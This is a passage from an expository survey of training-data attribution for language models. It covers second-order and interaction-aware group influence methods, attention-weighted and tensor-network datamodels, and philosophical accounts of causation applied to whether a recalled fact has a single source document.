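Adding up individual documents' scores is convenient because, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains, researchers can compute the scores once per query and then take the highest-scoring documents for a group of any size. But the sum ignores interactions between documents and can count near-duplicates several times.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, corrected the estimate of how the model's weights move. Let $\Delta_1$ be the ordinary first-order shift for a group that makes up a fraction $p$ of the training data. The corrected shift is

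$$\Delta_1 + \frac{p}{1-p}\left(1 - H^{-1}H_U\right)\Delta_1,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian for the whole dataset, $H_U$ is the average Hessian for the group, and the 1 in brackets stands for the identity matrix. The new term accounts for the fact that reweighting one example changes the curvature of the loss, and therefore how far reweighting another moves the weights. Multiplied out, it contains a contribution from every pair in the group.

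On handwritten digits with a linear classifier, the correction improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55% when the group was half of the training data. With a small neural network, the estimates with and without the correction were both too low, and neither correlated significantly with retraining. Basu and colleagues did not test language models.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the first-order shift of the weights and refine the second half of the calculation, which estimates how the query's loss responds to that shift. Let $f$ be the loss on the query, $N$ the number of training examples, and $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$ the shift associated with document $z_i$. The estimated rise in the loss when the group $S$ is missing is

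$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^{\top}\sum_{i\in S} u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} u_i^{\top} H_f\, u_j.$$

The first part is the usual sum of influence scores. In the second, $H_f$ is the Hessian of the query's loss, and each product $u_i^{\top} H_f u_j$ describes a pair of documents. The product is positive for redundant documents, whose joint removal raises the loss by more than the sum of their scores, and negative for joint causes. These signs are the reverse of those for the pairwise interaction defined above, because the formula measures loss rather than success.

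For example, suppose a model has one weight, with $\nabla f=0.1$ and $H_f=2$. Removing either of two near-duplicates shifts the weight by 0.2 (with $1/N$ already included) and raises the loss by 0.1 × 0.2 + ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 0.06. Removing both shifts the weight by 0.4 and raises the loss by 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, which is 0.08 more than twice the increase from removing one.

Heo and colleagues compared their estimate with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, from linear classifiers to a small image network. They deliberately chose groups of similar examples. Their estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, exceeding that of the first-order sum by up to 0.67. Adding the correction of Basu and colleagues either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

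Heo and colleagues also used the method on a language model, but to choose training data rather than to trace facts. They used each method to pick 5% of about 270,000 instruction-following examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The average scores over seven tests of mathematics, common sense and reading comprehension were 57.3 for the plain influence sum, 63.0 for random choice and 66.9 for the new method. The plain sum did worse than random choice, which they attribute to its picking many similar examples.

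When used to choose examples to add, the formula penalises documents that resemble those already chosen. It instead favours similar documents when used to find a set whose removal would stop the model from giving a particular answer, because every copy has to be removed.

### Where the pair terms can fail

The pair term might give the wrong sign for composed answers. In the toy model used earlier, the support for "Slovenia" was $s = ab + u$, where document 1 strengthens $a$ and document 2 strengthens $b$. Differentiating the loss $f(s)$ once with respect to $a$ and once with respect to $b$ gives

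$$f''(s)\,ab + f'(s).$$

The second part arises because each link adds more support when the other is strong, and it is negative because more support lowers the loss. With $a=0.8$, $b=0.5$, $u=0$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{-s})$, the total is 0.096 − 0.401 = −0.305, which correctly marks the two documents as joint causes. But the Gauss-Newton matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian $H_f$, keeps only the first part, 0.096, so the method would classify the documents as redundant. Heo and colleagues use a Gauss-Newton approximation in practice, so anyone applying the method to composed facts would first need to check for this error.

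Saturation also makes influence scores underestimate the effect of removing redundant documents together. In the example with ten statements, removing all ten would raise the loss on the answer by 4.02. The sum of first-order scores predicts a rise of 0.025, and adding the pair terms increases the prediction to 0.148, which is still far too low. The loss is so flat near the finished model that its slope and curvature there can't predict the steep rise further away.

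### Weighting documents by attention

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, studied higher-order corrections in general. Write $\phi(z) = H^{-1/2}\nabla L(z)$ for a document's corrected gradient. If third and higher derivatives are negligible, and the Hessian is replaced by a product of gradients, the second-order influence of a group on a query $q$ has the form

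$$\phi(q)^{\top}\sum_{i\in S}\big[c_1 + c_2\,\alpha(z_i)\big]\,\phi(z_i), \qquad \alpha(z_i)=\phi(z_i)^{\top}\sum_{j\in S}\phi(z_j).$$

The numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the sizes of the group and the dataset. The weight $\alpha(z_i)$ is larger for documents whose gradients point the same way as the group's. This resembles attention in a transformer, which also combines vectors using weights calculated from their similarity.

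Their method, AirRep, uses a simpler version of this idea. It turns texts into vectors, compares each document's vector with the query's, and averages the document vectors with weights that add up to 1. To train it, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter language model on 10,000 different subsets of 1,000 examples each. AirRep learned to predict which of two subsets would leave the model with a lower loss on a query.

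On four instruction-following datasets, AirRep's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient method. Without attention, AirRep's correlation was 0.20. Sun and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and did not trace individual facts.

The average makes AirRep better suited to redundant causes than to joint ones. Two copies of a document split the weight that one would get, so adding a copy doesn't raise the score. But a group can never score higher than its best member, so AirRep can't represent that documents 1 and 2 are useful together if neither is useful alone. However, AirRep was trained by comparing groups of equal size, so its scores for one or two documents may mean little.

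### Redundancy among more than two documents

Pairwise interactions may not be enough, as the nine country documents show. Removing two of them from the full dataset leaves seven, so the interaction between those two is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The interaction between document 1 and any one of the nine is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. Every pairwise interaction at the full dataset is therefore zero, although the model would lose the answer if all nine were removed.

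*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) addresses joint and redundant documents. A datamodel predicts how a model will perform based on which documents, or groups of documents, were in its training data. Researchers fit it to the results of many training runs. A linear datamodel gives each document a fixed contribution, regardless of which other documents are present.

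The paper includes a formula for questions that need one document from each of several sets of alternatives. Let $z_i$ be 1 if document $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and number the country documents 2 to 10. Then, for Ilse Varn's country of birth,

$$v = z_1\left[1-\prod_{j=2}^{10}(1-z_j)\right].$$

The formula has 511 terms when multiplied out, one of which involves all ten documents. A datamodel limited to pairs would miss most of them. But the formula can also be written as the difference of two products, $z_1$ and $z_1\prod(1-z_j)$. Heidari and colleagues limit the number of such products, or use a related chain of small tables, rather than limiting how many documents can interact. Two products for ten documents take only 40 numbers to specify. The fitted datamodel can then estimate Shapley values, interactions and the effects of removing groups of documents without further training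 runs.

They tested the idea on arithmetic questions that required three additions in a row, such as adding 4, 7 and 3 to a starting number. The training data came in 24 groups, some of which taught the same addition. After 512 training runs, their datamodels predicted the results for new combinations of groups better than the linear and polynomial alternatives did after 1,024 runs.

This is the only group method described here with a reported test on factual associations. In that fine-tuning test, it explained 0.668 of the variance in new training runs, compared with 0.579 for a linear datamodel. The linear model therefore already explained most of the variance that the better one did. The gain on fine-tuned facts also doesn't show that the method would work for facts learned in pretraining, where even a few hundred runs would be far too expensive.

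### Sixty-seven quadrillion pairs

Methods that need only one finished model avoid those runs, but they still have to compare documents. The corpus used by Chang and colleagues has 365 million passages, which form

$$\frac{365{,}000{,}000 \times 364{,}999{,}999}{2} \approx 6.7\times10^{16}$$

pairs, or about 67 quadrillion. At a billion pairs per second, scoring them all would take just over two years for a single query. The scores also depend on the query, so the next question would require the calculation again. By contrast, the time for single scores grows only in proportion to the number of passages.

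Researchers therefore have to narrow the corpus first. A shortlist of 1,000 documents has 499,500 pairs, which is manageable. But ranking documents by their individual scores can remove the ones the group method is supposed to find. In the example with nine country documents, document 1 would make the shortlist, but the other nine would all score zero. Searching for the question's words would also miss those nine.

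A better shortlist would combine several searches, including one for "Tolmin", and merge documents that state the same fact before scoring them. Merging the nine country documents leaves two units, each with a removal effect of 1. Researchers could then test all four combinations of those units by retraining on a small corpus, instead of the 1,024 combinations of ten separate documents.

Even on a shortlist, errors in two documents' separate scores could hide a small interaction between them, especially if the model was trained at a high learning rate. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, estimated the effect of leaving one example out of one training step by following the rest of the training run. Their first-order estimates became less accurate at higher learning rates and when more training followed the omitted example. For a Llama model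 with 1 billion weights, the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of actual retraining was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested and 0.28 at the highest.

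## Whether a recalled fact has a source

Anyone who asks "Which document did the model get this from?" assumes that there is such a document. Research on attribution often starts from a similar idea. Zhu and Cangelosi, for example, describe the goal as tracing predictions back to the specific training examples that shaped them, and they make this precise by asking what would change without a particular example. The everyday question assumes more, which can be written as five premises:

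1. The answer depends on the training data.
2. There is a set of documents without which the model would lose the answer.
3. There is only one smallest set of this kind.
4. That set has one member.
5. That member states the fact.

A set is "smallest" here when the model would still recall the answer if any one of the set's documents stayed in the corpus. Two smallest sets can therefore differ in size.

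### Losing the answer

The first premise is safe to assume because an untrained network produces random text, so even a guess depends on training data. The exception is a multiple-choice test, where an untrained network is sometimes right by luck. The second premise follows because deleting the whole corpus would lose the answer.

However, a set can meet this condition without being anything like a source. If the corpus contained no Slovenian text, the model couldn't answer "Kje se je rodila Ilse Varn?" ("Where was Ilse Varn born?"), because it couldn't read the question. If the model was guessing from her surname, it might keep giving the same answer until someone had deleted all the pages about Slovenians called Varn.

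Philosophers have described the same problem with questions about causes. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, points out that "What causes influenza?" is an incomplete question. It could mean why some people catch influenza and others don't, or why only some people fall ill when the virus is present. He calls the range of cases being compared the causal field. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, makes a similar point about forest fires. Oxygen is normally part of the background, but someone studying fires on Mount Everest might list it among the possible causes.

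For Ilse Varn, one could treat all the text that teaches the model Slovenian as background, so that document 1 determines whether the model can recall the fact. But it isn't always obvious which text belongs in the background. Varied "celebrity" biographies helped Allen-Zhu and Li's model recall facts about other people. Those biographies could count either as background or as causes of answers about people they never mention.

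"Lose" is also stronger than causation requires. Nadkarni and colleagues define a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data. The data need not be the only cause, and accuracy need not fall to zero. A document that raises the probability of "Tolmin" from 60% to 90% has contributed to the answer, even if the model would usually have given it without the document.

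### One set with one member

When a model combines documents to produce an answer, there may be more than one smallest set of documents whose removal loses that answer. If the model combines documents 1 and 2 to answer "Slovenia", removing either one loses the answer, so there are two smallest sets with one document each. The next premise, that a smallest set has only one member, fails when several documents reword the same fact. If any one of five biographies is enough for the model to answer "Tolmin", all five must be removed to lose the answer, so the only smallest set contains all five.

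Translation can work like composition. For example, a correct Persian answer about Einstein may need English text about his life and Persian text that shows how his name is written. A remedy that Ma and colleagues tested for the reversal curse can also work like composition, since the model needed both a sentence about Alice's husband and a sentence stating that Bob's name is Bob.

Facts inferred from many hints violate both premises. Suppose eleven documents give distances from City 50337, and the model needs any six of them to identify the city as Paris. Removing any six leaves only five, so the smallest sets whose removal stops the model from identifying the city have six documents each. There are 462 such sets, and no document belongs to all of them.

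### A document that states the fact

A model's answer may depend on a single document that doesn't state the fact. In a corpus without documents 1 and 2, the only Varn mentioned might be Marta Varn, a Slovenian skier who appears on one page. If the model guesses "Slovenia" for Ilse because of that page, the first four premises are true and the last is false.

The opposite mismatch can occur with reversed questions, which give the town and ask for the rest of the fact. Document 1 states the fact, but the model's answer may depend on another text that names the town first.

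### Four accounts of causation

The second premise is a version of the "but-for" test, which Halpern describes as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. Under this test, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. The test fails when lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match and either alone would have started the fire. The fire would have happened without the match, and also without the lightning, so neither is a cause under the test.

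Several accounts of causation are meant to do better, and two familiar examples are enough to compare them. In the joint case, the model needs both document 1 and document 2 to produce "Slovenia". In the redundant case, either of two biographies is enough for it to produce "Tolmin".

**Mackie's INUS condition.** Experts blame a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit was not enough by itself, because the fire also needed something inflammable nearby and no working sprinkler. Nor was it the only way to start a fire, since someone could have knocked over an oil stove. Mackie calls it an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, the fire occurs exactly when

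$$(A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y,$$

where $A$ is the short circuit, $X$ is everything else it needed, and $Y$ covers all the other ways to start the fire. Neither $A$ nor $X$ is sufficient alone. Someone who names $A$ as the cause usually also claims that $A$ and $X$ were present, and that no alternative in $Y$ that works without $A$ was.

In the joint case, document 1 is $A$, document 2 belongs to $X$, and $Y$ might include a museum catalogue that calls Varn Slovenian-born. If the corpus has no such catalogue, document 1 is a cause of the answer, and by the same reasoning so is document 2. In the redundant case, neither biography is a cause, because each is an alternative to the other and both are present.

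Mackie's cricket example shows how a document can avoid this result. An injured wicket-keeper can't bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either failure alone would have lost the match, but the injury caused both, so it still caused the defeat. The same reasoning applies to Document 1 if nine documents place Tolmin in Slovenia. Document 1 belongs to all nine pairs that would be enough for the answer, so it is a cause, while none of the nine country documents is. Mackie adds that a cause can be redundant in special cases, so this basic account is not his full account.

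The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). As Halpern states it, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred, and that set is sufficient for the outcome but would not be without the event. In the joint case, the two documents form a sufficient set, and each is necessary to it. In the redundant case, each biography is a sufficient set by itself, so both are causes.

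Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it still seem sufficient for death, which would make Claire's poison a cause of her death. The word is equally unclear for training data, since a biography may be sufficient with one random seed but not another.

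*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) replaces the ordinary-language conditions with equations. Each document's variable is 1 if the document is in the corpus and 0 if it isn't, and the answer is 1 if it is correct. The joint case is then answer = min(document 1, document 2), and the redundant case is answer = max(biography 1, biography 2). Roughly, a document is an actual cause if the answer depends on it after some change to the other variables, with a restriction on which changes are allowed. If the second biography is deleted, the answer depends on the first, and the reverse is also true. Both biographies are therefore causes, as are both documents in the joint case.

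**Degree of responsibility.** Like the NESS test, this definition treats the joint and redundant cases alike. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, separate them with a number,

$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause in question. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before any one of the remaining six could change the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. It is also 1/6 for each of the eleven distance documents.

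| Account | Joint case | Redundant case |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Both are causes | Neither is a cause |
| Mackie's basic account | Both are causes | Neither is a cause |
| NESS test | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| Halpern and Pearl | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

With nine country documents, document 1 has a responsibility of 1 and each of the others has 1/9. The nine responsibilities therefore add up to 1, the same as document 1's, whereas the nine Shapley values add up to only a tenth of the credit. But, unlike Shapley values, responsibilities don't add up to a fixed total. Halpern also calls the formula naive and mentions an alternative that halves the responsibility for every change needed, which would give each country document 1/256.

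### When the first document gets there before the second

Order raises the further problem that philosophers call preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if hers had missed. Most people would call only Suzy's throw a cause.

If two biographies state Ilse Varn's birthplace and the model learned it from the first, it may have had little left to learn from the second. In equations that record only whether each biography is in the corpus, both are causes of the model's recall. We can add two variables, one for whether the model learned the fact from the first biography and one for whether it learned it from the second, which happens only if it didn't already know the fact. Then only the first biography is a cause. Halpern and Pearl accept this kind of disagreement because, on their definition,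 a causal claim is true only relative to a particular set of equations.

Neither set of equations quite fits a language model. The second biography still changes the weights a little, and because models gradually forget earlier training data, it may be the reason the model can still recall the fact at the end of training. Halpern considers it an advantage of the approach that people can argue about which equations describe the world better. For training data, those arguments would need evidence from inside the training run.

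A researcher who can't tell which explanation is right can average a document's responsibility over the possible ones. Chockler and Halpern call this average the degree of blame. Suppose three explanations of the answer "Slovenia" seem equally likely. The model may have needed document 1, which gives the document a responsibility of 1. Either document 1 or pages about other Varns may have been enough, which gives document 1 a responsibility of ½ if those pages count as one group. Or the model may have guessed without using document 1, which gives the document a responsibility of 0. The average is ½, and it depends on the researcher's uncertainty as much as on the model.

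### One training run or all possible runs

The discussion so far has assumed that a set of documents determines the model's answer, but in real training the answer can also depend on the random seed. If a model retrained without document 1 still answers "Tolmin" with one seed but fails with another, it is neither true nor false that removing the document makes the model lose the answer.

One response is to fix the chance events, as Deng and colleagues do when they leave a document out of a single training step and keep the starting weights and all the other data the same. Apart from small differences from the hardware, the effect of leaving it out then has a definite value for the run that produced the model. But that value describes only one step of that run. A document used in two steps has two such effects, and neither is the effect of deleting it from the corpus.

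Mlodozeniec and colleagues take the other route and compare the distributions of possible models with and without a document. They describe several ways to measure the difference:

- **Mean influence** is the change in the average output.
- **Variance influence** is the change in how much the output varies between runs.
- **Wasserstein influence** measures how far one distribution has to move to turn into the other.

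An invented example shows why the average may not be enough. Suppose that every model trained with a certain document gives "Tolmin" a probability of 0.6. Without the document, 60% of the runs produce a model that gives it a probability of 1, and the other 40% produce one that gives it 0. The average is 0.6 in both cases, so the mean influence is zero, but removing the document raises the variance from 0 to 0.24. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving 60% of the runs by 0.4 and 40% by 0.6, which gives a Wasserstein influence of √0.24, or about 0.49.

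Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder version of this in a small regression task, where the example with the largest mean influence was not the one with the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing the example with the largest Wasserstein influence made the outputs much more uncertain. To estimate such effects without retraining for each document, they train several models on the full data, calculate how each model's weights would shift without the document, and compare the outputs before and after that shift. Their tests used small datasets, such as measurements of concrete and images of handwritten digits, and did not involve recalled facts.

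They also argue that removing a single document is a meaningful test but a noisy one, because one document in a large corpus barely changes the distribution and it takes many runs to see the difference. For example, suppose removing a document lowers the share of runs that recall a fact from 90% to 80%. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a researcher would need about 200 runs with the document and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

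The distribution across training runs is the right thing to study for a developer choosing data for the next model. It is less directly useful for explaining why a particular model output "Tolmin", because that model came from one run, and a document that matters in most runs may have made no difference in that one.

### Five definitions of a source

"Source" could mean at least five things:

- a document that entails the fact;
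- a document whose removal loses the answer;
- a smallest set of documents that is sufficient for the answer;
- every document, in proportion to its share of the credit;
- the document after which the model first gave the right answer.

The table applies them to the cases covered so far, using the Shapley value for credit. Its simplifying assumptions are that the model reads the corpus once, forgets nothing and isn't affected by chance, and that text which teaches a language is part of the background. Another assumption is that the model needs any two of five biographies, any three of thirty pages about other Varns, or any six of eleven distances.

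| Case | Entails the fact | Removal loses the answer | Smallest sufficient set | Share of credit | First right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated once | Document 1 | Document 1 | Document 1 | All to document 1 | Document 1 |
| Five rewordings | All five | None | Any two | 1/5 each | The second one read |
| Asked in Slovenian | Document 1 | Document 1 | Document 1 | All to document 1 | Perhaps a later Slovenian text |
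| Guessed from the surname | None | None | Any three pages about other Varns | 1/30 each | The third such page read |
| Reversed, with a second text that names the town first | Both texts | The second text | The second text | All to the second text | The second text |
| Composed | None | Document 1, and also document 2 | Both together | ½ each | Whichever came second |
| Inferred from distances | None | None | Any six | 1/11 each | The sixth one read |

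The definitions agree completely only in the first row. Under the removal definition, three of the seven cases have no source, although the answer came from training data in each of them. A smallest sufficient set always exists under these assumptions, but there are ten possible pairs of biographies and 462 possible sets of distances, and no reason to prefer one over another. Dividing the credit avoids that choice by giving every document a share. Giving 1/30 of the credit to a page about another Varn may be fair, but few people would call that page a source for Ilse's country of birth.

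The last definition sounds the most like learning, but it also depends the most on the order in which a model happens to read its documents. In the Persian experiment, the model had finished its English training before it read any Persian. If it then learned to state an English fact in Persian, the text that completed that learning was Persian and may not have stated the fact. If the five biographies came in a different order, a different one would count as the sole source. The definition is also hard to apply. Researchers usually have only occasional copies of a model saved during training, and Nadkarni and colleagues note that even frequent copies can be several million documents apart. Between two copies, a model may also learn an answer, forget it and learn it again.

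### Where the question makes sense

One could object that these puzzles come from choosing awkward examples. Many facts that people want to trace, such as a private address or a false claim from a single website, are stated in only one place. For such facts, all five premises can be true, and every definition in the table gives the same result. It would be pedantic, like blaming oxygen for a house fire, to reply that the model also needed other text to learn ordinary English.

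This objection holds for facts that are stated once, recalled, and too specific to guess, but not every rare fact meets those conditions. On Christoph and colleagues' fitted curve, a single sentence naming both of a fact's entities raises their larger GPT-2 model's chance of a right answer only from 12% to about 18%. If the curve were exact, about two-thirds of the right answers about facts with one such sentence would have been right without it. Their models were small, and a larger one may learn more from a single sentence. A street address is also much harder to guess than an answer from a list of candidates. Still, finding the only document that states a fact is not enough to show that the model learned it there.

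Another objection is that most readers don't care how the model came by an answer. They want to know whether it is true, and a reliable supporting document is enough for that. This is correct in all seven cases. Someone checking that Ilse Varn was born in Slovenia can read documents 1 and 2, whether or not the model guessed from her surname. The table lists "None" for composed facts, but a reader can check them by combining two documents, even if no single one entails the answer.

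The objection doesn't help someone who wants to change a model's output. Suppose the model gives the wrong town for Ilse Varn, and a search finds one web page with the same mistake. Deleting the page and retraining will correct the answer only if it depended on that page. If the model had inferred the town from her surname, it would make the same mistake again.
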